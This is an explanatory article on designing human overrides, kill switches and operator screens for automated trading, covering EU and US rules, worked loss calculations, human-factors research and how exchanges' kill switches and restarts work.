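# Designing human overrides and operator screens for automated trading

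## What can be stopped in automated trading, and by whom

Automated trading is the use of computer programs to decide on, place or manage orders in financial markets. Some programs choose what to buy or sell. Others take an order that a person has decided on and work out when, at what price and in what pieces to send it to an exchange or similar trading venue. EU law uses the term algorithmic trading and defines it broadly, covering any order for which a computer sets even one parameter, such as timing, price or quantity. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without algorithms has become the exception.

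Automated trading programs send orders faster than people can read them. According to the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), people passed most US exchange orders along by telephone and on paper until the early 2000s, and everyone who handled an order had a chance to notice a clerical error. Automation removed those chances, and firms, brokers and exchanges have replaced them with automatic checks on orders and ways for a person to step in. These ways of stepping in are called human overrides, and the person using one relies on the operator's screen for information. Errors can cause large losses quickly. On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a US market maker, sent a large number of unintended orders to the New York Stock Exchange and cost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes.

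### The path of an order

In an invented example, a fund's model rates a share as cheap, and the fund decides to buy 200,000 shares at about €40 each, for a notional value (quantity times price) of €8 million.

The model's output is at first only a signal, such as a score or a price forecast. A portfolio manager can ignore it, scale it down or disconnect the model. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, is the EU's rulebook for firms that trade by algorithm. It separates investment decision algorithms, which pick the instrument to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which take over once that choice is made.

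When the fund accepts the signal, it becomes a parent order to buy 200,000 shares. A person can still approve, resize or reject the whole order.

An execution algorithm then slices the parent order into child orders, say 400 orders of 500 shares, each worth €20,000. Nobody reads 400 child orders one by one, so the trader intervenes through the algorithm, by pausing it, slowing it down, changing its price limit or cancelling whatever remains of the parent order. If the trader cancels after 150 child orders have traded, the fund owns 75,000 shares worth €3 million and has to decide what to do with them.

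Next, a router picks the venue for each child order. A simple router does only that, but a smart order router may also alter the order, in which case ESMA counts the router itself as algorithmic trading. A person can remove a venue from the router's list or stop the router.

Before an order leaves the firm, pre-trade controls automatically check its price, value and volume, as well as the number of messages the firm is sending. If these controls stop the order, a person may be able to release it.

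Where firms apply these checks matters as much as how strict they are. If the fund capped every order at €50,000, an algorithm that restarted by mistake when it should finish could still send another 400 orders of €20,000, leaving the fund with €16 million of shares instead of €8 million. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply value and volume limits to both the parent order and its child orders, and to check the running total.

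A fund that is not a member of the exchange sends its orders through a broker, which then runs its own checks. The exchange may run more checks before the order reaches its matching engine, the system that pairs buyers with sellers. An order that is not matched becomes a resting order, which the fund can still cancel or amend. Once an order has traded, the fund can no longer cancel it, but it can resell the shares at whatever price it can get or ask the exchange to adjust or annul the trade under its error policy.

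A person has fewer options as a trade moves from signal to venue. At the signal they can change the trading idea, but once the order reaches the venue they can only stop the part that has not traded yet.

### Two meanings of override

The word "override" covers two very different acts. Override of the system means that a person stops, changes or replaces what a trading algorithm is doing or proposes. For example, a trader sees the price rising quickly as the algorithm buys, and cancels the rest of the parent order. Override of a control means that a person lets an order proceed although it has triggered a limit or warning. For example, the screen warns the trader that an €8 million order is above the desk's usual €5 million, and the trader confirms it anyway.

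Stopping an algorithm and confirming an order past a warning carry opposite risks, because the first takes orders out of the market and the second puts one in. The usual worry about stopping is that the person will hesitate, act too late or be unable to reach the right button, whereas the worry about confirming is that it is too easy. RTS 6 is accordingly designed to make stopping fast and overriding a block almost deliberately slow. A firm must be able to cancel its unexecuted orders "immediately, as an emergency measure". To send an order that its own controls have blocked, it needs a procedure that the European Commission reserves for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The procedure requires verification by the risk management function and authorisation by a designated individual.

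The two kinds of override are not perfect opposites. Stopping can add risk, because a trader who halts a hedge halfway leaves the firm with a residual position, meaning the holdings and unhedged exposure that remain after trading stops. A block can also catch an order that would have closed a dangerous position. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, says in its *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) that a kill switch may let risk-reducing orders through while it holds back the rest. Still, a firm that gives both kinds of override the same button or permission will probably get one of them wrong.

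### The controls and who holds them

Five types of control do most of the stopping.

| Control | What it does | Who sets or triggers it | Who can lift it or let an order past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Rejects an order outside fixed price, value, volume or message limits | Trading, risk and compliance staff set the limits; the check runs by itself | Never the trader alone |
| Soft block | Holds an order at a lower threshold and warns the trader | The desk, ideally with risk and compliance staff | The trader |
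| Automatic suspension | Disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions | The firm sets the number; the system counts | A designated member of staff, who re-enables the system |
| Kill switch | Blocks new orders and cancels unexecuted ones | The trader, the risk function, the broker or the exchange | Depends on who used it; a client should not be able to undo its broker's decision |
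| Venue-level halt | Interrupts trading in an instrument for everybody after an extreme price move | The exchange | The exchange |

Traders are closest to the algorithm and usually notice trouble first. They may set their own limits, within the ceiling set by the firm's risk manager. They also have the most reason to let a strategy run a little longer, which may be why RTS 6 also requires monitoring by a risk function that does not report to the trader and can challenge what the trader does. Under ESMA's strict reading, the head of a trading desk does not qualify, because that person is not independent of the desk's traders. An IT department does not qualify either, because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge them. Compliance staff need either direct access to the kill switch or constant contact with someone who has it.

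A broker that lets clients trade under its exchange membership is responsible for the orders they send, so it keeps its own controls separate from theirs. Under the EU rules, only the broker may change the parameters of those controls, and its systems must be able to stop a client's order flow entirely. Similarly, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that only the broker providing access can adjust a customer's credit limit during the day, and that it may not hand this control even to an affiliated firm. FIA recommends that a trader with access to the exchange's kill switch should be unable to reverse a stop that the broker has ordered. A trader at a client firm who is blocked by the broker can do little except telephone the broker.

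An exchange sees all the orders in its own market but none placed elsewhere. When researchers at the Chicago Fed interviewed more than 30 vendors, brokers, trading firms and exchange and clearing professionals, one exchange said it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved the price sharply, but not one that built up a position slowly. When a trading firm cleared through several brokers, each broker saw only some of its trades, and some firms could not work out their own total exposure. Yet some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks to catch errors. Two of the four clearing brokers interviewed, two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms (which trade with their own money) and every exchange had experienced at least one runaway algorithm. One firm added pre-trade checks after its first incident, but a correction to the faulty code introduced a bug that caused a second.

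Those interviews are from 2012 and the sample was small. RTS 6 has since required firms to be able to calculate their outstanding exposure in real time, and under FIA's 2024 guidance the trader, broker and exchange each apply a maximum order size for their own reasons. In 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten proprietary trading firms. According to Mondaq's *FCA Findings Following UK Review Of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, all ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not clearly defined who owned them. Ten firms is also a small sample, but the finding suggests that unclear ownership is now a bigger weakness than the controls themselves.

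### The rules that require them

RTS 6 sets out detailed rules under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. It requires a kill switch (termed "kill functionality" in the regulation), pre-trade controls on all orders, automatic suspension after repeated executions, and real-time monitoring. The terms "hard block" and "soft block" come from ESMA's briefing, not RTS 6. The briefing treats hard blocks as compulsory and soft blocks as strongly recommended, but it is not binding. The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU.

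In the United States, the main rule for securities is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in 2010. It requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that look erroneous or duplicated. The adopting release in the Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule does not cover futures.

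The American duty follows from access to the market, so it applies whether a person typed the order or a program generated it. The checks must be automatic unless people handle the order by hand from start to finish, with no electronic system helping to execute it. The duties in RTS 6, by contrast, depend largely on whether the trading is algorithmic, and this has given firms a reason to argue that theirs is not.

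*Algo-Trading*, a 2026 article in the German trade publication DAS INVESTMENT, reports that asset managers commonly have an algorithm generate a batch of orders, for instance to rebalance a portfolio, and an employee release them all with one click. Firms took that click to be human intervention that kept them outside the rules on algorithmic trading. ESMA rejects this because the algorithm has still determined the parameters of the orders, whoever authorises them afterwards. The firms' reading has some support in MiFID II, whose definition of algorithmic trading refers to "limited or no human intervention". Still, ESMA's reading seems to describe control better, since a person who approves several hundred orders at once can stop the batch but can hardly judge what is in it.

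### Where AI enters

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 addresses AI specifically. In trading, AI is used mostly at the first step, to generate signals. ESMA reports that some market participants now do this with reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward), deep learning and neural networks, and generative AI. Conventional trading algorithms then turn the signals into orders, cancellations and executions, "often directly with no human intervention".

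In the fund's case, that would remove the two points at which someone could have changed the idea. A person could still pause the execution algorithm, and the pre-trade controls would still run, but those controls check the size and price of an order, not whether buying the share was sensible. ESMA therefore wants firms to calibrate them for the full range of signals the system might act on, including signals from technology that does not always give the same output for the same input. It also warns that small recalibrations of a model can add up to a material change in its behaviour that nobody has tested.

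How much trading works this way is hard to establish, and ESMA gives no figures. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in mid-2026 that investors were using AI largely for lower-risk tasks such as research, though the use of autonomous agents could grow rapidly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had said in April that the financial system had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, according to CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active adoption of AI agents. But more than half of those were pilots, and the uses the article lists are fraud detection, customer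 service and back-office work. These accounts are compatible if AI-generated signals are established at some specialised firms but still rare across the market.

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. According to ESMA, algorithmic trading was not among them as of February 2026, although the list is open to review every year. The Act may still require disclosure when a trading system deals directly with natural persons. So for most firms, the duty to keep an AI-driven strategy under human control comes from the trading rules above.

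Later statements from regulators have mostly emphasised those existing duties. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setter, proposed non-binding practices that include human approval for high-risk actions by AI agents, such as transactions above a set threshold. The Bank of England is studying with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements whether authorities should have circuit breakers or kill switches that work across a whole market, which would be broader than any control in the table. The FCA had already declined to write rules specific to AI, according to Mondaq's *FCA Launches Review About How AI Will Reshape Retail Financial Services*. In its guidance of 24 November 2026, the FCA expects firms to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are and can manage the risks "in real time and in stress situations", according to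 Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. ESMA and the national authorities will spend part of 2027 examining how investment firms use AI, including whether human oversight is adequate where AI can affect the service investors receive, according to Teleborsa's *L'ESMA e le autorità nazionali esamineranno l'uso dell'AI nei servizi di investimento* (2026).

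## Deciding what stops automatically and what waits for a person

When a trading algorithm goes wrong, the firm keeps losing money until a person or a program stops it. Whoever does so has to detect the fault, decide that it is one and then act. The loss up to that point is roughly:

loss before a stop = rate of loss × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose an algorithm starts buying shares by mistake at $2 million a second, and selling them later costs the firm 0.2% of their value. The fault costs $4,000 a second. An automatic stop that trips after half a second limits the loss to $2,000, but if a person takes 90 seconds to stop the algorithm, the loss reaches $360,000.

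A firm can see where to save time by breaking the delay into its parts. Suppose the trader spends 40 seconds noticing the fault, 35 deciding what to do and 15 reaching the right button. An alarm that gets the trader's attention after five seconds would save $140,000, while a button that takes no time to reach would save at most $60,000.

A firm can also use the formula to work out how long a person has to respond. If it will tolerate a loss of $50,000, the trader has 12.5 seconds to notice a fault, understand it and stop it. An algorithm that buys only $20,000 of shares a second loses $40 a second, so it would take almost 21 minutes to lose the same amount. A person can reasonably supervise the slow algorithm, but the fast one needs an automatic stop.

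The formula probably understates the cost of long delays, because it assumes the rate of loss stays constant. After 90 seconds the firm in the example owns $180 million of unwanted shares, and selling that many is likely to push the price down. If the cost of selling rose to 0.5%, the loss would be $900,000. Real faults can also cause losses much faster than this one. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 averaged about $163,000 a second.

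### When to stop under doubt

In most incidents the trader does not know at first whether the algorithm is faulty. A burst of buying may come from a bug, or the strategy may be reacting correctly to news. The trader then has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let F be the cost of a needless stop, including missed trades, interrupted hedges and the work of restarting. Let L be the further loss if the fault is real and the trader waits. If the probability of a fault is p, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping is cheaper when:

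p > F / (F + L)

With F at $50,000 and L at $360,000, the threshold is about 12%. The trader should therefore stop the algorithm even when the odds are seven to one that nothing is wrong. Most stops made at those odds will prove needless, and a firm that blames its traders for each one will teach them to wait too long.

L depends on the length of the wait. If the trader can settle the question in ten seconds, L is only $40,000 and the threshold rises to 56%, so it usually makes sense to check first. If the check takes five minutes, L is $1.2 million and the threshold falls to 4%.

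F varies just as much. A market maker, a firm that continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, loses its income when it stops and may be unable to hedge what it holds. It may also breach a duty to the exchange to keep quoting. If F came to $2 million, the threshold would be about 85%, so the firm should keep trading until it is fairly sure of a fault.

The duty to quote may add less to F than it seems. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, cite 2021 terms under which the London Stock Exchange required derivatives market makers to be present for only 50% of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam had the same requirement and waived it in exceptional circumstances such as extreme volatility. But when a market maker leaves, everyone else has fewer prices to trade at. The firm's own F leaves out this harm to others, so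 it is too low for the market as a whole. Min and Borch suggest that regulators reconsider these duties, while accepting that market makers sometimes need to use the kill switch.

A firm can make the choice easier by stopping less of its trading, for less time. Pausing one algorithm for half a minute might cost $5,000, while stopping the whole desk costs $50,000. With L still at $360,000, the pause is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds 1.4%.

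Nobody will calculate p during an incident, so the formula is more useful beforehand, when the firm can calmly estimate F and L for each algorithm and decide how suspicious an event must be before an automatic control or a person stops the algorithm.

### Why people supervise automation badly

So far the example has assumed that the trader is watching and able to take over. Research on other automated systems gives reasons to doubt this. In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the remaining tasks, notably monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Operators must then check the work of a system that was installed because it does the job better than they do.

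People are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, which found that even a highly motivated person could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Watching a monitoring screen on a quiet trading day is a similar task. Making the operator keep a log is a common remedy, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

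Even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because the computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more variables into account. Bainbridge thought operators could judge only whether the results looked acceptable. In trading, a person can see that a position is growing in an unusual way but cannot verify each order that built it.

Taking over from an automated system is also hard. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching lacks that understanding, and skills fade without use. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

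Experiments support her point about taking over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system (a program that applies stored expert knowledge) and studied what people did after it failed. People made slower decisions after the failure when their situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on, was low. They lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

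This suggests that person and machine should share a task, which designers had usually given wholly to one or the other. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) explored various degrees of sharing in a dynamic control task, one in which the situation keeps changing while the person works. Researchers testing this approach in simulators have reported better performance and safety, both in normal running and after failures. On this evidence, a trader who sets an algorithm's pace and price limits during the day would take over more quickly than one who has only watched it.

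Nearly all of this work is old, and none of it studied traders, but the problems do not seem to have been limited to the machines of the time. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to identify where Bainbridge's ironies persisted. The basic argument also gets stronger as machines get faster, since human reaction time stays about the same.

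Bainbridge advised making a shutdown automatic where it is simple and cheap. A person can handle the shutdown if the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever the expense. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. When a failure develops at a speed between these, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until it takes almost no thought.

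### What traders miss and what they catch

The best evidence on traders themselves comes from a reporting system at a large energy trading firm. *Human factors in financial trading* (Leaver and Reader, 2016) covers 750 incidents that staff logged voluntarily over two years, anonymously if they wished. An incident was any event that led, or could have led, to a loss or unwanted exposure. The number of incidents was equal to about 1% of the firm's transactions. The firm's controls detected and fixed 70% of the incidents before they caused harm.

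Leaver read every report and coded one or more causes for each. Reader coded half of the reports as a check, and the two agreed well. Slips and lapses, such as typing an extra digit, contributed to 61% of incidents, poor situation awareness to 51% and poor teamwork to 40%. When a slip was the only cause, the incident usually ended as a near miss because someone or something later in the process caught it. Failures were more likely when situation awareness and teamwork were both poor.

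These figures depend on what people noticed and were willing to report. Leaver and Reader regard the 1% as conservative and suspect staff report typing errors more readily than bad judgement. Only 3.6% of incidents were coded as decision-making problems, which seems too low for a trading floor.

*Near misses in financial trading* (Leaver, Griffiths and Reader, 2018), a follow-up study, examined how errors get caught. In 1,000 near misses, slips and lapses contributed to 52% of the errors and problems with computer interfaces to 21%. Teamwork helped to catch 65% and situation awareness 46%. Errors were typically caught slowly and methodically, as in one incident logged at the firm. The middle office, a support team that checks the traders' figures, found a gap of £93,000 one morning between the database and its own calculation. It asked the systems team, which discovered that a crash had deleted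 some parameters and left the trading book using old ones.

The sample contains only errors that a person or system caught, so it cannot show how many errors people miss. Most are mistakes in booking, pricing and communication, which staff can find by comparing records, so the sample provides little evidence about whether anybody could stop an algorithm that loses $4,000 a second. The two studies do support leaving slow discrepancies to people, provided that more than one team looks at them.

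### How one firm used its kill switch

Min and Borch give a rare account of people stopping a fast system. They and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews across the industry between 2017 and 2020. They also did fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff whose machine-learning system trades futures in Chicago.

In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both transatlantic cables that carried the firm's fast connection. The trading system, in the exchange's data centre near Chicago, kept running normally, but staff in London learned from an automatic alert that they could no longer monitor it properly. The head of trading led the response. He switched to a slower monitoring tool supplied by the exchange and consulted the engineers, the network provider and the exchange. He decided the slower tool was not good enough and activated the kill switch. The connection came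 back about twelve hours later, and staff reconciled all orders with extra care.

Min and Borch say that trading firms routinely press the kill switch when losses become excessive. Tyler Capital used it without any sign that the algorithm was faulty. Under the stopping rule, this can be sensible because, without good monitoring, a fault could take a very long time to detect. L then becomes very large, and even a small probability of a fault justifies a stop.

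But it took staff almost 30 minutes to do it. If the system had been losing $4,000 a second, as in the invented example, the delay would have cost almost $7.2 million. Trading was unaffected, and Min and Borch think most firms would have reacted much faster to a critical failure. Still, they found Tyler Capital more committed to reliability than the other firms they encountered. For instance, it had hired a law firm to put it through a simulated market disaster and the regulatory questioning that would follow. They conclude that even a well-organised firm may need comprehensive automated controls to back up its staff.

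### The dispute over automatic triggers

Some practitioners go further and want machines to do the monitoring. Lauer, a former high-frequency trader at Citadel who took part in an SEC roundtable after the Knight Capital incident, argues in WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?* that people lack the capacity to monitor such complex systems and that firms need "computers monitoring computers". The Chicago Fed took a milder position in 2012, recommending automated controls at every step of a trade, with people overseeing the process. Among the controls that might have contained Knight's loss, it listed limits on how many orders can be sent in a given period, how large a position a firm can build up in a day and how much it can lose. A computer can enforce all of these limits without determining why one was reached.

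That lack of understanding is also the main objection to automatic triggers. A computer can detect unusually heavy buying, but it cannot easily determine whether a bug, a large client order or news caused it. Because serious faults are rare, even an accurate trigger will mostly fire at healthy algorithms. Suppose an algorithm develops a serious fault on one trading day in 10,000, and a trigger catches 99% of those faults but also fires on one healthy day in 1,000. Over a million trading days, it would produce 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 9% of alarms would be real. That is below the 12% threshold for the $50,000 stop, so stopping at every alarm would lose the firm money, but it is well above the 1.4% threshold for the $5,000 pause.

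Automatic triggers that are each sensible alone can also do harm together. The standard example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop if the exchanges' direct price feeds disagreed with the slower public feed. That day, the New York Stock Exchange's public data for several stocks ran more than 20 seconds late on average, while its direct feeds ran about 0.008 seconds late. The systems detected the mismatch and stopped trading, which left fewer buyers in a falling market. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once losses pass a set level, can also start a downward spiral because each sale lowers the price and may trigger the next.

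US regulators concluded that these pauses did not play a dominant role in the event, but later researchers whom Min and Borch cite consider the feed problem a critical part of it. It is also unclear whether people would have done better, since human traders were confused too and some stopped trading. Prices recovered after the Chicago futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, although earlier halts in New York had not helped.

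Each pre-trade check also delays the order, so most of the trading firms that spoke to the Chicago Fed and had built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies. A trigger can also break without anyone noticing. Bainbridge asked who would notice a faulty alarm system, given that operators stop paying attention to automation that has worked well for a long time.

The case against automatic triggers is strongest for large stops that are expensive to reverse, such as a firm-wide shutdown by a market maker, and much weaker for a brief pause of one algorithm. The main argument for automatic triggers is speed, which matters much less when restarting than when stopping. So for many faults, it makes sense for the computer to pause the algorithm and for a person to decide whether to restart it. The EU's automatic suspension after repeated executions already works this way.

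Where a person makes the decision, the firm can set a deadline based on the loss it will tolerate. If nobody responds by then, the system automatically pauses the algorithm. The table applies this reasoning to common faults. A firm with unusually high stopping costs or an unusually fast algorithm would classify some of them differently.

| Fault or event | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order far outside fixed price or size limits | Automatic stop of that order | A simple rule can identify it, and blocking one order usually costs little |
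| Order rate far above the algorithm's limit | Automatic stop of the algorithm | Losses can become large within seconds |
| Loss or position beyond the algorithm's hard limit | Automatic stop of the algorithm | The firm has already decided how much it will risk |
| Repeated executions of the same strategy | Automatic pause, human release | The repetition may be intended, but waiting to find out is expensive |
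| Price feeds that are late or disagree | Automatic pause, human release | The algorithm may be trading on wrong prices, but a long absence can harm the market |
| Heavy trading during unexpected news, within limits | Human decision, with a deadline | The strategy may be working correctly |
| Loss of monitoring while trading looks normal | Human decision, with a short deadline | Nobody may notice a later fault, but a backup tool may be good enough |
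| Suspected fault in a half-finished hedge | Human decision, with hard limits still active | Stopping leaves a residual position that somebody has to manage |
| Position that grows slowly but stays within limits | Human decision | There is time to investigate, and the reason may lie outside the system |
| Mismatch between trading records | Human decision by more than one team | Staff can compare records and ask colleagues before a loss occurs |

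## Building a kill switch

A kill switch has to block new orders and cancel the ones already in the market. In the adopted text of RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), the article on the kill switch, Article 12, requires only that a firm be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it connects to. If the firm only cancelled orders, a faulty algorithm could keep sending new ones. Other articles require the firm to be able to shut the algorithm down, and FIA's 2024 guidance describes a switch that typically both blocks new orders and cancels existing ones.

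Article 12 also requires the firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order it has sent. The firm needs this information to stop one algorithm without stopping the others.

FIA regards the kill switch as a last resort and says it may be redundant where traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate pre-trade controls. That seems too optimistic, because pre-trade controls check orders, and a firm may need to stop an algorithm whose orders all pass those checks, as Tyler Capital did when it could no longer monitor its system.

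### What happens during a stop

Suppose the fund buying 200,000 shares in 400 child orders of 500 shares each decides to stop. By its own records, 150 child orders have traded, 20 are resting at the exchange and five are in flight, meaning the fund has sent them but the exchange has not yet acknowledged them.

The fund blocks new orders first, because a running algorithm may replace whatever the fund cancels. The block sits at the fund's gateway, the last of its own programs an order passes through. The gateway must still let cancellations out. FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) similarly recommends that message throttles, which limit how many messages a firm can send, never reject a cancellation. This matters because a large stop may produce thousands of cancellations at once.

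The fund then cancels its resting orders. It can send the cancellations itself or use the exchange's kill switch, if there is one. Exchanges' kill switches differ in what they cancel. The table compares three, based on CME Group's *Kill Switch* and *Enforcing Kill Switch* for its Chicago futures exchange, Rule 7.19 in NYSE's *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC*, and Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* for its futures exchange.

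| Exchange | What a user can stop | What the switch does | Gap to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME Group | One trading session ID, a trading firm or a whole clearing firm | Blocks new orders and cancels day orders and longer-lasting ones | Leaves mass quotes in place, and cancels nothing while the market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens |
| NYSE | A firm's market ID or a sub-ID within it | Offers separate instructions to cancel auction-only orders, cancel all other orders and block new ones | A user who gives only one instruction leaves the rest undone |
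| Cboe | A firm ID, for futures, options or both | Blocks new orders and quotes, with cancellation optional | The block ends when the system restarts for the next trading segment |

Options market makers rely on mass quotes, which are single messages that carry prices for many contracts. CME's switch does not cancel these quotes, so a market maker that used only the switch could still have live prices in the market. It would have to cancel them separately. CME Group's *Message Impact* lists a request to cancel all quotes among the messages that the switch lets through, but a request to cancel quotes in one instrument appears to be blocked.

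Next, the fund has to find out what happened to every order. Suppose the exchange confirms 16 of the 20 cancellations, reports that three orders traded before their cancellations arrived, and does not answer the last request. The fund now knows that 153 child orders have traded, for a total of 76,500 shares. The unanswered cancellation and the five orders in flight could add another 3,000 shares, worth €120,000. Until it hears more, the fund knows only that it owns between 76,500 and 79,500 shares.

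Orders in flight are easy to miss because they left before the fund blocked its gateway and may reach the exchange after the first round of cancellations. A block at the exchange would reject them on arrival. Without that block, the fund has to send a second round of cancellations. It should also treat an order as live until the exchange confirms the cancellation, since an unconfirmed order may have traded, wholly or in part.

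Traders who have to guess whether their orders went through can lose a lot of money. In May 2012, a technical error at Nasdaq kept some investors from learning whether they had bought shares in Facebook's stock market debut. The Chicago Fed reports that some of them entered their orders many times, and that the Swiss bank UBS is said to have lost more than $350 million.

The fund can settle most doubts by checking a drop copy, a record of its trades that the exchange sends separately from the normal trading connection. FIA's 2015 guide recommends comparing drop copies with the fund's own records in real time, and RTS 6 requires this wherever the exchange or broker supplies the data in real time. In 2012 the Chicago Fed found that some exchanges sent drop copies within microseconds and others only at the end of the day. A stop is complete when the exchange's records show no live orders. An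 empty list in the fund's own system is weak evidence, because that system may have failed.

If the electronic records disagree, the fund can telephone the exchange. CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)* describes a desk that tells callers the status of their orders, cancels orders on request and checks that the cancellation is complete. A caller may have to supply the firm ID, trader ID, account number, order number and instrument, so it makes sense to keep those details outside the trading system.

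### Hold, hedge or unwind

Once no orders are live, the firm can list its remaining positions. The list should show what the firm holds in each account, how much it would lose if the market moved 1% against it, and which hedges are missing.

The fund wanted its 76,500 shares, so it can simply hold them. A firm that bought by mistake has a harder choice. Consider the faulty algorithm that bought $180 million of shares in 90 seconds:

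- If the firm holds the shares overnight and they fall by 2%, it loses $3.6 million.
- If it sells them at once at a cost of 0.5%, it certainly loses $900,000.
- If it hedges by selling $180 million of index futures at a cost of 0.01%, it pays $18,000 and is largely protected against a fall in the whole market. It still loses $1.8 million if the shares do 1% worse than the index.

Hedging first and selling slowly is often a reasonable compromise, because it removes much of the risk quickly without forcing a large sale. It also fits RTS 6, which requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage its outstanding orders and positions. That other way needs its own route to the market, because a firm that has blocked all its connections cannot sell anything until it lifts a block.

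### A stop that creates risk

Some algorithms reduce risk, and stopping them leaves the firm exposed. Suppose a market maker has sold options on a share index. An algorithm buys and sells index futures to keep the book flat, so that a small move in the index neither makes nor loses money. A trader sees strange prices from the quoting algorithm and stops everything, including the hedging. The book is flat at that moment, but the firm becomes exposed as the index moves.

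An option's sensitivity to the index changes as the index moves. For each 1% the index rises, this book's exposure changes as if the firm had sold another $20 million of the index. For each 1% it falls, the exposure changes as if the firm had bought the same amount. In both cases, the added exposure loses money if the index keeps moving in the same direction.

After a 3% move the exposure is $60 million. It grew steadily from zero, so it averaged $30 million along the way, and the loss is:

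½ × $60 million × 3% = $0.9 million

The loss grows with the square of the move, so a 6% move would cost $3.6 million, four times as much as a 3% move. This assumes that the sensitivity keeps changing at the same rate, and it excludes the income the firm earns as the options it sold approach expiry.

A selective stop would block the quoting algorithm and leave the hedging algorithm running. If the hedging algorithm returned the book to flat after every 1% move, each step would cost ½ × $20 million × 1%, or $100,000, and the 3% move would cost $300,000. Hedging after every 0.5% move would halve the total to $150,000, before trading costs.

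Hedging can give a worse result than not hedging. If the index rose by 3% and then fell back to where it started, the unhedged book would have lost nothing, while the book hedged at every 1% move would have lost $600,000 over six steps. The firm still hedges because it cannot know whether the market will come back, and a large move in one direction could be ruinous.

A selective stop needs a gate that calculates the book's exposure separately from the hedging algorithm and passes only orders that reduce that exposure. After a 2% rise the book is short by $40 million, so the gate would allow purchases of up to $40 million and no sales. The gate must also count unfilled orders already at the exchange. If those include $15 million of purchases, it should allow only $25 million more, or the firm could buy too much and end up long.

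FIA accepts switches that let risk-reducing orders through, but the three exchange switches in the table have no such filter. A firm can partly make up for this by separating its order flows in advance. On CME, it could give the hedging algorithm its own session ID and stop only the session that sends quotes. On Cboe's futures exchange, it could block options and leave futures open. If the hedging algorithm is also suspect, the firm has to stop it too, and a trader has to hedge by hand over another route.

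### Restarting

A restart can repeat the original fault or add a new one, as happened to the firm in the Chicago Fed's interviews whose repair caused a second runaway algorithm. A reasonable set of conditions would be:

- Staff have found the fault, or have removed the part of the system that contains it.
- Every order is accounted for, and the firm's positions match the records of its exchanges and brokers.
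- The algorithm has loaded those positions. If the fund's algorithm still counted 150 trades when 153 had taken place, it would buy 1,500 shares too many. If it started again from zero, it would buy another 200,000.
- Somebody other than the trader has approved the restart.
- The algorithm starts with low limits, which the firm raises once it behaves as expected.

RTS 6 supports much of this list. A person designated by senior management must authorise any substantial update, and a hurried repair may well count as one. The firm must also set limits on prices, order numbers, positions and venues before it deploys an algorithm. ESMA includes changes to the kill switch's logic among those after which firms should consider retesting.

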